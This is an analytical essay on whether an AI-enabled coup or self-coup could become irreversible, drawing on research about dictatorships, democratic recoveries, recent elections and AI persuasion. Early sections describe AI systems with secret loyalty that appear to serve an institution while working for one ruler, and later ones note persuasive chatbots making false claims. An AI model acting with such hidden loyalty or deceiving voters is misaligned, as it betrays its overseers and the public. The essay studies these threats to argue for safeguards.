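# Would an AI-Enabled Seizure of Power Be Irreversible? The Argument for Safeguards in Advance

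## What does it mean to say an AI-enabled seizure of power would be irreversible?

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a person or small group illegitimately takes control of a state by relying on artificial intelligence for work that once needed many human supporters. It may be a military coup, or a self-coup, in which a leader who legally holds office removes the limits on their own power. Some researchers argue that such a seizure could be irreversible, meaning that once it had succeeded, nobody inside or outside the country could undo it. They conclude that limits on how governments, armies and AI companies use AI have to exist before the first attempt succeeds.

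Suppose the prime minister of an old democracy postpones an election, and the supreme court orders her to hold it. The court has no troops. In an ordinary state its order works because other people act on it: officials print the ballots, police officers refuse to arrest the judges, and generals tell the prime minister that they will not move against parliament. These soldiers, police and officials are her enforcers, the people who carry out a ruler's orders and can refuse to. Now suppose that AI systems run the police, the army's drones and the public payroll, and that all of them treat her instructions as final. The newspapers print the court's order and most of the public agrees with it, but the election does not take place because nobody is left who could enforce the ruling.

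This case depends on AI systems having singular loyalty, which means they obey one person or a small group above the law. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this property in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Such loyalty can be open, and it need not begin with a plot. In one of their scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. When the loyalty is secret, the system appears to serve an institution while it works for someone else, as a human spy does.

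Loyalty of this kind would also matter after the seizure, because human supporters can change their minds. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine a regime that stores a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of it. Whether anyone could build such a model is disputed. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because machines lack the fears and attachments that keep human subordinates obedient.

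### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, with the questions that test each step, the argument runs as follows.

1. People ended past seizures through a handful of exit routes, such as insider coups, mass uprisings, election defeats, foreign intervention and the ruler's death. How long have past seizures lasted, and what ended them?
2. Advanced AI could close each of these routes. Could elections, courts and the press still remove the ruler? Could a ruler do without human soldiers, officials and workers? Could surveillance stop all organised resistance? Could foreign states or rival holders of advanced AI undo the seizure? Would the regime survive its founder, and would its AI stay loyal?
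3. A first success could therefore be final. How long would a regime last if several of these premises held together?
4. Learning from that success would then come too late, because a society can reform its institutions only while it still controls them. Does the risk of irreversibility justify acting before a first seizure?
5. Safeguards must therefore come first. Which safeguards must exist beforehand, and could a would-be ruler remove them?

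This kind of argument is older than modern AI. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), starts from a passage in George Orwell's *1984* that lists four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest from outside, a revolt of the badly governed masses, the rise of a strong and discontented middle group, and the rulers' loss of confidence in themselves. A ruling class that guarded against all four would stay in power permanently. This follows only if the list is complete, and nobody has shown that any such list is. Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman review past causes of instability in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) and say their list is not meant to be exhaustive. They conclude from it only that the instability of past states is weak evidence against stable ones in future.

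The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who claims that AI could close every route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes several paths to catastrophe, likewise argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The argument also moves from what AI *could* do to what people *must* do, so it needs a premise about likelihood and cost.

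### How long is irreversible?

The word "irreversible" has a definite meaning only for a specified period. A seizure of power is irreversible for a given period if no exit route has a substantial chance of working in that time. The weakest version of the claim is that domestic institutions could not correct the seizure for a decade or more. A stronger version is that the regime would outlast its founder. The strongest is that it would last indefinitely, which some of these authors take to mean millions of years.

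Regimes without AI have already met the two weaker standards. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, in Caplan's account, and only military defeat removed the Nazis after twelve years. The Soviet state outlived both Lenin and Stalin. Someone who claims that a seizure of power could go uncorrected for a decade therefore only has to show that AI could bring this about in countries whose institutions have so far prevented it. No regime has come close to lasting indefinitely, so the claim that one could has to rely on reasoning about the technology.

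Arguments that a seizure of power would be irreversible often begin with one meaning of the word and end with another. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, holds that extreme concentration of power through AI would "probably be hard to reverse". Its first reason is that once machines do all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their effect because people have no labour to withhold and no force to exert. That is a reason to expect no correction from within. The guide then points out that human dictators die, whereas a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values "permanently into the future". This moves directly from outliving the founder to lasting forever. The guide adds that a lone global hegemon would face no external threats. That is true, but taking over one government does not make anyone a global hegemon,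 and 80,000 Hours itself says that there might be a long path between the two.

Davidson and colleagues make a similar jump when they write that coup leaders "could potentially stay in power indefinitely" because their AI systems could go on working for the same goals long afterwards. But a ruler's goals might well outlive the ruler, so the survival of those goals doesn't mean that the ruler stays in power. They hedge the claim with "could" and "potentially", and include it among the reasons why coups matter. Most of their report is about whether a coup could succeed at all.

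In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a short hold on power could become a long one. He supposes that the leaders of a world government can very probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to make it very probable that they will hold power for the next twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had made the same point two years earlier, arguing that an institution can start out stable for a few decades and use that time to become more stable.

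If each stage had, for illustration, a 90 per cent chance of success, a regime's chance of completing five stages and lasting 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 310 years would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. That figure is high because the odds stay constant while the stages double in length. This requires the annual risk of collapse, meaning the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year ends during that year, to halve at every stage. If the risk stayed at its first-decade level of roughly 1 per cent, the chance of lasting 310 years would be about 4 per cent. The regime's long-term survival therefore depends on whether its rulers can keep halving the risk at each stage. MacAskill's example also begins with a world government, which has no foreign enemies.

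Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such persistence is feasible but mostly leave aside how likely it is. Their case that an institution could last for millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and given it the means to defend itself. A coup in one capital would fall far short of that condition. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects, but he cares much more about which values persist than about whether a particular ruler or regime does. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. An earlier article by 80,000 Hours put the risk of "stable totalitarianism", a regime that lasts for millennia or longer, below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. Both figures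 also reflect the chance that such a regime never arises, so neither is an estimate of how durable one would be.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever just isn't at issue", because even a power that dominated Earth would meet competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. The argument for safeguards changes little if he is right, since even a regime that lasted eighty years would outlive nearly all the adults who saw it begin.

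### Two definitions of lock-in

Much of this literature uses the term "lock-in". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote him, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". In *The Precipice* (2020), he describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". One of these is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but in a terrible form. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he spoke of "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and humanity may never escape.

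Those three authors reject this definition because "impossible to change" always means impossible *for someone*. Applying it requires saying which beings count and what options each of them has, which is hard for beings built to dislike certain changes. The invented prime minister could restore elections tomorrow, so change is possible for her. Her security systems could physically let the court's officers through, but their makers built them not to want to, so it is unclear whether the situation counts as changeable. MacAskill similarly objects that a definition based on having no escape leaves out rulers who could change course but never will, and he regards these as central cases.

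Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations similar to ours. With this definition, we can ask how likely free elections are in the long run, before and after the seizure, without deciding what the security systems "can" do. They acknowledge as a drawback that the definition counts a rash decision to freeze today's opinions as lock-in just as much as the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument. MacAskill, who adopts the definition, adds that there is no sharp line for how much uncertainty has to disappear.

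Either lock-in in this sense or irreversibility can occur without the other, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. If nobody can remove a junta for fifteen years, but it then collapses and leaves the country much as it was, its seizure of power was irreversible for those fifteen years but locked in very little. Conversely, MacAskill suggests that whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence could shape the long-run future even if the form of government later changed dramatically.

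### The AI that the claim assumes

Davidson and colleagues say the risks they describe depend on AI far more capable than that of April 2025. These systems would surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and could control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous on a large scale only after governments and armies have deployed such systems.

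By December 2026, part of that gap has closed. AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, but governments and armies still depend on people.

Weaker AI systems can still help a ruler. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and finds that choices such as overreliance on automation, centralised data and gaps in oversight can strengthen coercion and erode accountability under any regime, even without highly accurate or advanced AI. This is evidence about entrenchment, which is what a ruler does after taking power to make removal harder, but it does not show that removal would become impossible.

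### Adapting after the harm

Still, it is reasonable to expect institutions to cope, as they have with earlier abuses. In 1975 and 1976 a US Senate committee exposed how the intelligence agencies had spied on American citizens, and in 1978 Congress put much of that surveillance under a special court. In response to how the Nazis had dismantled the previous republic, West Germany's 1949 constitution barred any amendment that would abolish the basic principles of its democratic order. Reforming institutions after a harm has occurred and been recognised is called reactive adaptation. 80,000 Hours accepts that it might be enough for AI too, since voters, civil society and the media will try hard to keep the power they have.

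Lawmakers who wait have the advantage of knowing what went wrong. A pre-emptive safeguard, a limit set before any AI-enabled seizure has succeeded, relies on a forecast, which may be wrong. MacAskill wants early action, but he expects many of the proposals he lists in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) to turn out misguided or even harmful.

AI may advance too fast for institutions to keep up, but irreversibility is a stronger reason to adopt safeguards in advance. Slow reform allows more damage in the meantime, though later reform can still repair much of it. An irreversible seizure of power would rule out later reform. The American inquiry worked because Congress could still summon witnesses and pass laws. The West Germans wrote their new constitution only after foreign armies had destroyed the old regime. In both cases, reformers had control of the state, or had regained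 it, before they could learn anything useful from the harm. If an AI-enabled seizure prevented reformers from regaining control, its victims might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to act on it. Davidson and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards have to be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup.

The reply is weaker for everyone outside the country concerned. If one state became a permanent dictatorship, the others could learn from it and still reform. Learning would come too late everywhere only if the first successful seizure gave its leaders power over the rest of the world, which Davidson and colleagues think is possible if it happens in the country at the frontier of AI development. The seizure would also have to come without warning. A failed attempt might well come first, and institutions could learn from it while they still had the power to change the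 rules.

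## How long have past seizures lasted, and what ended them?

Most dictators forced from power since the Second World War were removed by people on their own side. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik listed every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by non-constitutional means. That excludes natural deaths and regular procedures such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He found 316 such leaders and could establish how 303 of them lost power.

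| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His definition covers both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. The military played a part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the period, according to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016). The military can also decide whether an uprising succeeds. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force,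 and within three days he was under arrest.

Replacing soldiers and officials with machines would leave a ruler few insiders to fear, but it would not necessarily remove two thirds of the danger he faces. Svolik counted leaders, so unstable countries weigh heavily in the total. A country with five coups in a decade supplies five times as many cases as a man who rules for forty years. Coups still rank first, however, when Svolik leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year. A ruler whom no insider removes also stays in office longer, giving him more time to face an uprising or an invasion. The table also omits ordinary election defeats and natural deaths, which anyone arguing for irreversibility must account for. These and similar regular exits made up about a third of all leadership changes.

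### Rulers, regimes and autocracy

The median dictator held power for three and a half years, or six years excluding those who fell in their first year, according to McGovern's *Dictators Who Dominate* (2016), which uses Svolik's data. The mean is higher, at 7.2 years, because a few dictators ruled for decades. About one in ten lasted twenty years or more.

A regime can outlive its ruler, however. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the group that had governed under Sadat stayed in power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), therefore track regimes instead of leaders. They define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group a country's leaders can come from and who influences policy. A regime ends when those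 rules change. Officers or former officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but they divide the period into three regimes because a different group took control in 1969 and again in 1971.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz's data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, for a total of 4,587 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). *New Data Set*, an earlier manuscript of the same article, puts the median life of a regime at 14 years. The median was only eight years among military regimes, in which officers rule together and restrain one another, and personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments. Monarchies and regimes run by a dominant party lasted far longer.

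The annual risk of collapse varied just as widely. It was about 13 per cent for military regimes and about 2 per cent for monarchies, though there were only nineteen monarchies, of which twelve collapsed during the period.

An AI-enabled seizure that left one person in command of the army, the police and the treasury would most resemble a personalist regime. Past personalist regimes were short-lived, with a median duration of eight years, and they usually fell together with the ruler. That record is a fair starting point for someone who doubts that an AI-enabled seizure would be irreversible. But personalist dictators, despite their wide discretion over people, still relied on them to do the work of governing, and often kept power by balancing rival groups of supporters against one another. If AI did that work, the ruler would have fewer groups to balance. How far the eight-year figure applies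 depends on how many human supporters he would still need.

### What followed the end of a regime

More than half of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to a new autocracy. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, so fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes brought democracy. In Iran, mass protests drove out the Shah in 1979, and an autocracy led by Muslim clerics replaced his monarchy.

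Democracy followed in nearly three quarters of cases where a regime lost an election or its own members changed the rules, but in fewer than one in five where an invasion, coup, uprising or insurgency forced it out. Geddes and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't control for other differences. Countries where rulers agree to negotiate might have democratised anyway.

More than 80 per cent of personalist regimes ended by force. Their leaders have good reason to resist giving up power, since 69 per cent faced exile, prison or death after losing it, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. The prospects for democracy improved after the Cold War. Between 1990 and 2010, about half of the personalist regimes that broke down were followed by democracy, as were about two thirds of the dominant-party regimes that did.

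People who want safeguards in advance are worried about losing self-government, so the length of an unbroken stretch of autocracy is a better guide to irreversibility than the length of a single regime. Such a stretch may contain several regimes, and its median length was 23 or 28 years, depending on the data set, compared with 14 years for a single regime. If a general overthrew an AI-enabled ruler and kept the same AI systems under his own command, the first regime would have ended, but the citizens would be no closer to a free election.

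### Coups and self-coups

Fewer than 70 per cent of coup leaders are still in power the following year, fewer than half last two years, and fewer than a quarter last six, according to *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023). Their risk of losing power is highest at the start and falls afterwards. This gives some support to the idea that a ruler who survives the first years can use them to become more secure, but six years of falling risk are weak evidence that it would keep falling for centuries.

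Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that the great majority of successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most of those after 1991 led to competitive elections within five years. One explanation is that after the Cold War, foreign governments increasingly made aid and the lifting of sanctions conditional on democratic reform, so new rulers who needed both had to promise elections.

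A coup leader can hold an election and stay in power. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who seized power in Gabon in 2023, held a presidential election in April 2025 and won it with more than 90 per cent of the vote. Other juntas have abandoned their promises to hold elections. Mali's officers spoke of elections and reform when they took over in 2020, but in July 2025 their appointed legislature gave the junta's leader a renewable five-year term without an election.

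Dahl and Gleditsch studied why some coups make a country more democratic and others make it more autocratic. They compared the exact dates of coups, mass protests and changes in political institutions around the world, and found that a coup makes change in either direction more likely. The direction depended largely on whether there was a popular movement. The effect of mass mobilisation on democratic change almost doubled when there was also a coup, while successful coups without such a movement tended to produce more autocracy. The Portuguese officers who overthrew a 48-year dictatorship in 1974 set out to end the colonial wars and reform relations between the army and the government, not to create a democracy. Many people feared that the Marxists among them would impose a dictatorship of their own, but large demonstrations over the following year strengthened the moderates.

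Researchers have proposed several ways a coup can lead to reform, all of which depend on the new ruler's weakness. He may need foreign aid or public support against rivals who might stage the next coup, or he may fear what will happen to him if he loses power by force. A ruler with a loyal automated army would have less to fear from rivals, but he might still need foreign trade and money, so past coups give no reason to think that all of these pressures would disappear at once.

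*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular transfers of power from 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders who seize office from outside in a coup have shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than those who carry out a self-coup. Part of the gap probably reflects who attempts a self-coup. A sitting president has already assembled supporters and survived the early period in which many coup leaders fall, and he may act only when he expects to win. Leaders who carry out self-coups can still lose power. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in 1992 with the army's support and stayed in power until November 2000, when his government collapsed after television stations broadcast a video of his intelligence chief bribing a congressman.

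The comparison is worrying in the case of AI because an incumbent already has lawful command of whatever AI systems the state uses. A prime minister who ignores the supreme court would therefore start from a stronger position than someone who tries to seize power without already holding office.

### Rulers who escaped their allies

Some dictators have freed themselves, without AI, from the people who put them in power. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to overthrow them, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. He illustrates the difference with Machiavelli's contrast between the King of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, and the Turkish sultan, whose ministers were his slaves.

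A ruler moves from one position to the other in steps. He takes a little power from his allies, perhaps by dismissing a minister or putting his own man in charge of the secret police. The allies could rebel, but many don't, because they are unsure of success and may die if they fail. A later rebellion is then slightly less likely to succeed, so the ruler can take more. After enough steps, no rebellion by his allies could succeed.

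Few rulers get that far, because any step may provoke a coup. If, for illustration, each of five steps carried a one-in-five risk of a successful coup, only about a third of those who tried would complete all five. McGovern argues that purges work similarly. They anger the remaining allies and raise the danger at first, but they also break up the networks of trust that conspirators need. Stalin turned first on Leon Trotsky's faction, then Nikolai Bukharin's, and eventually destroyed much of the old revolutionary guard.

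AI could let a ruler skip this dangerous stage. If it gave him direct control of the army's drones and the state's payroll from the first day, his allies would lose their power before they could react. This is a serious point for the irreversibility argument, since established autocrats have lasted far longer than most dictators. Stalin ruled for about thirty years, Muammar Qaddafi for 42 and Fidel Castro for about fifty.

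Yet these rulers all eventually left power. A stroke killed Stalin, an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising with NATO air support overthrew Qaddafi. Castro retired, leaving his regime in place. Svolik's theory predicts that once a ruler's allies can no longer act against him, he will most likely leave power for a reason unrelated to them. Stalin was already safe from his inner circle by the late 1930s, so AI that gave a ruler the same protection would not be enough to make his regime permanent. It would also have to defeat uprisings and foreign armies, and keep the ruler's death from ending the regime.

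### How far the record applies to AI

No AI-enabled seizure of power has yet succeeded, so nobody can measure how long such a regime lasts. All the failure rates in these data come from governments that needed human enforcers. If AI removed that need entirely, the rates would describe a different kind of state. They would still be a reasonable starting point if AI removed only part of the need, but they would have to be lowered, and the data don't show by how much.

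Between 1946 and 2010 rulers acquired television, electronic eavesdropping and computerised police files, yet their regimes continued to fall. This is evidence against the assumption that a new instrument of control makes a government permanent. It is weaker evidence against the claim about AI, because people still had to listen to the tapes, read the files and make the arrests.

The record also covers only sixty-five years, so it provides very little evidence about whether a regime could last a thousand. Most of the dictatorships in the data had ended by 2010, but 54 were still in power.

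### The fall of the Assads

One of those 54 was Syria's. Hafez al-Assad took control in 1970 in a coup within the ruling Baath Party and governed until he died in 2000. His son Bashar, an eye doctor whom the family had called home from London after his elder brother died, succeeded him within weeks. The regime had outlasted its founder, which most personal dictatorships do not.

In 2011 protests against Bashar al-Assad grew into a civil war. His regime lasted another decade after Geddes and colleagues, finishing their manuscript a year or two into the war, described it as "falling as we write". Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah helped Assad recover most of the big cities, the front lines froze in 2020, and in May 2023 the Arab League readmitted his government. By then many diplomats had concluded that he had won.

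On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and Hama on 5 December. On 8 December they entered Damascus and Assad fled to Russia, ending his family's 54-year rule. The rebels' leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president the following month without a popular vote.

Well-informed people had thus been wrong both when they expected the regime to fall and when they expected it to survive. A quiet decade is weak evidence that a regime's annual risk of collapse is low. A government can look equally calm whether that risk is 1 per cent or 7 per cent, and even at 7 per cent it has almost an even chance of lasting ten years. Anyone who declared an AI-enabled regime irreversible because it had faced no serious challenge for some years could be making the same mistake.

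The Syrian case is less useful for judging whether AI would change the outcome. Assad's foreign allies were busy with other wars, and his badly paid conscripts abandoned their positions. On 4 December he ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but the army kept retreating. An automated force would not have deserted because of low pay or a wish to go home to family.

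## Could elections, courts and the press still remove the ruler?

In April 2026 Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán, who had spent sixteen years reshaping the constitution, the election law and much of the press to his advantage. Whether AI could make such a removal impossible depends on what elections, courts and the press need in order to work.

### What each institution needs

A court needs people who will carry out its judgments. Alexander Hamilton conceded in *Federalist* No. 78 (1788) that judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive to give their rulings effect. In 1957 President Eisenhower had to send paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a federal court's order that a school admit black pupils. A government can also block a judgment by omitting a routine step. In March 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a law that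 would have crippled it, and the prime minister's office refused to publish the ruling in the official gazette, where judgments must appear before they take effect.

An election can remove a ruler only if the count is honest and the loser leaves. Thousands of officials and party witnesses each see part of the count, so a large fraud is hard to hide. It is harder to guarantee that the loser will leave. A defeated ruler usually leaves because he expects the police and the civil service to stop obeying him, or because he thinks he will be safe in opposition and might win next time.

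A free press needs sources who will talk, a way to reach the public, and readers who can act together on what they learn. Vladimiro Montesinos, the Peruvian intelligence chief whose videotaped bribe brought down Alberto Fujimori, kept records of what he paid. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) and found that the owner of a television channel typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician or a judge. Montesinos evidently thought television was the most dangerous of the three. Canal N, a small cable news station he had not bribed, broadcast the tape.

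### How often countries have recovered

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to rate elections, courts, media freedom and other features of government. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used these ratings in *When Autocratization is Reversed* to find every case since 1900 in which a country became much less democratic and then recovered. They first called these cases "democratic turnarounds" and later "U-turns".

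Their definition uses an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. A decline counts if the score falls by at least 0.10 in total, and a recovery counts if it rises by at least as much. The recovery must begin within five years of the end of the decline. They chose five years because most countries hold an election in that time and a later recovery probably has little to do with the original decline.

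By this measure, 98 of the 204 declines in democracy that had ended by 2022 (48 per cent) turned into recoveries. The share was 42 per cent before the mid-1990s and 70 per cent afterwards (32 of 46). In 93 per cent of the recoveries, the country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy or exceeded it.

These figures make recovery look more likely than it is. The 70 per cent leaves out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022, including Hungary's, so it favours declines that reversed quickly over those that drag on. If none of those 40 countries recovered, the recent share would fall to 37 per cent. Allied armies, rather than voters or judges, brought about some of the earlier recoveries by freeing countries from Nazi occupation.

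A country can also make a U-turn while its ruler stays in power. In Tunisia, President Kais Saied carried out a self-coup in 2021 and later held elections that most parties boycotted. Those elections raised the country's score enough to count as a U-turn, though Saied was still president. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out that about half of the cases in which a country regained its old score began and ended without democracy.

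Their main objection is that recent recoveries don't last. They looked only at countries that returned to democracy, and asked whether each kept its new level for five years. About 80 per cent of the recoveries before 1994 lasted that long, but nearly 90 per cent of those since then did not. Even the two recent successes, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year. This is a serious objection to treating a U-turn as a lasting recovery. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that institutions can remove a ruler, since a country can become less democratic again under a new one. In Zambia, voters ousted Edgar Lungu in 2021, and his successor, Hakainde Hichilema, has since restricted the opposition.

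A V-Dem policy brief of January 2025 reported that about 80 per cent of democracies that began to decline became autocracies, and that about half of those recovered soon afterwards. Independent courts, clean elections and a united opposition helped most, while legislatures could do little once a decline had started. Successful recoveries typically began within four to six years, or about one electoral term. No democracy that broke down had regained its former level of democracy after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

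The newest figures are less encouraging than the historical ones. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025 and only 18 becoming more democratic. Ten of the 18 were reversing an earlier decline in democracy, and five of those ten, including Brazil and Poland, had stopped the decline before democracy broke down. Governments that are becoming more autocratic most often attack the institutions that a recovery would need. In 32 of the 44 countries, the government had increased media censorship, and in 25 it had made the bodies that run elections less independent.

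### Three elections

Poland's Law and Justice party took office in 2015. It replaced judges on the Constitutional Tribunal and gave a minister the power to hire and fire the heads of public television and radio. Yet in October 2023, on a turnout of 74 per cent, opposition parties won 248 of the 460 seats in parliament. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the government, first let the sitting prime minister try to form a new cabinet, but he lost a confidence vote in December and Donald Tusk replaced him. Law and Justice had never gained control of the vote count, the largest private broadcaster or most of the big cities.

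The party's appointees stayed in office after its government lost power. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the Tribunal obstructed Tusk's attempt to take politics out of public broadcasting, and how Duda used his veto to protect the Tribunal. Tusk lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override the veto. Two years after the change of government, Nord and colleagues still rated Poland below its 2015 level.

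Hungary had declined much further, more than any other country in the current group of long declines, and V-Dem had classed it as an autocracy since 2018. Orbán's allies owned hundreds of news outlets, but a few independent ones survived online. In February 2024 one of them, 444, reported that the president had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse in a children's home. The president resigned within days. Péter Magyar, a little-known insider once married to Orbán's justice minister, then attacked the government in an interview on an independent YouTube channel. Two years later his party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, as n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reports. The new parliament elected him prime minister on 9 May.

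Orbán's own election law probably helped end his hold on power. It gives extra seats to the strongest party, which for years was his. In 2026 it helped give Magyar the two-thirds majority that Tusk never had, and so the power to amend the constitution. On 13 July parliament passed an amendment designed to remove President Tamás Sulyok, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The same package set age limits for constitutional judges. Sulyok, whom Orbán's party had put in office, signed it and stepped down within the week. He told reporters that he respected the letter of the law and had no choice, The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reported.

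This result weakens V-Dem's ten-year rule but does not refute it. Voters removed a ruler seventeen years after the country's decline began, but nobody knows yet whether Hungary will regain its former level of democracy. Stan (2026) reports in *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria* that Magyar wants a new constitution. He would write it with the same kind of majority that Orbán used to write the last one, and Bianchi and colleagues warn that new governments often keep the powers they inherit.

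Venezuela's opposition won the July 2024 presidential election and could prove it. The country's voting machines print a tally at each polling station, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Volunteers collected and published copies from more than 80 per cent of the machines. These tallies gave Edmundo González about 67 per cent of the vote and President Nicolás Maduro about 30. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing results by polling station. The supreme court endorsed the declared result, the security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and González fled to Spain. Maduro stayed in office until American forces captured him in January 2026, and his vice-president succeeded him.

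All three countries had a unified or well-organised opposition and millions of people willing to vote against the government. In Venezuela, the public also knew the true result in more detail than most electorates do. But Poland and Hungary had officials who announced the government's defeat and a government that gave up power. AI could prevent voters from removing a ruler without changing their minds if it made those officials unnecessary and made it safe for the loser to stay in office.

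### Orders that carry themselves out

Suppose the prime minister who postponed her country's election also orders the electoral roll closed and the judges' salaries stopped. Human officials take days to carry out each order. Someone asks a lawyer whether it is legal, someone else tells a journalist, and a few refuse because a court might later hold them personally responsible. These delays give judges time to hear a case before the orders take effect. An automated administration could carry out both orders within minutes, before the judges could rule, and nobody would be left to enforce a later ruling against her.

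Even without AI, governments can act before judges can stop them. In March 2025 a US federal judge told the government to turn back planes carrying deported Venezuelans, but the planes landed in El Salvador. The administration argued that a spoken order didn't bind it and that the planes had already left American airspace. V-Dem's experts lowered their ratings of the US government's compliance with the courts that year. But the country's overall score for judicial limits on the executive fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, while its score for legislative limits fell from 0.86 to 0.61.

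Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a better guide to what automation adds. From 2016, a fairly simple computer program compared welfare payments with averaged tax records and sent repayment demands with little human checking. It wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people before a court case in 2019 led the government to concede that the method was unlawful. Automation spread the harm far faster than the courts could respond, but the courts eventually prevailed because ministers and officials accepted that they had to stop the program and refund the money. Speed alone therefore makes judicial correction late and expensive, but courts can still correct the harm unless those who control the system can also ignore the judgment.

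Requiring a human to approve each decision often fails as a safeguard in practice. An official who approves a thousand orders a day is unlikely to notice that one of them is illegal. *From Democracies to Autocracies* examines six systems, including American licence-plate cameras, a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck and a Chinese policing platform. Two weaknesses recur. The people who are supposed to check the machine's output don't follow the rules for doing so, and authorities use data gathered for ordinary administration for policing and political punishment.

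### Persuasion and control of information

Conversational AI can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The version they optimised most heavily for persuasion moved people's agreement with a statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed. In the conversations they followed up, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and more of the claims made by the most persuasive versions were wrong.

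People's choice of candidate seems harder to influence, at least where they already have firm views. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots before three national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. Poland's 2025 presidential election was decided by less than two percentage points.

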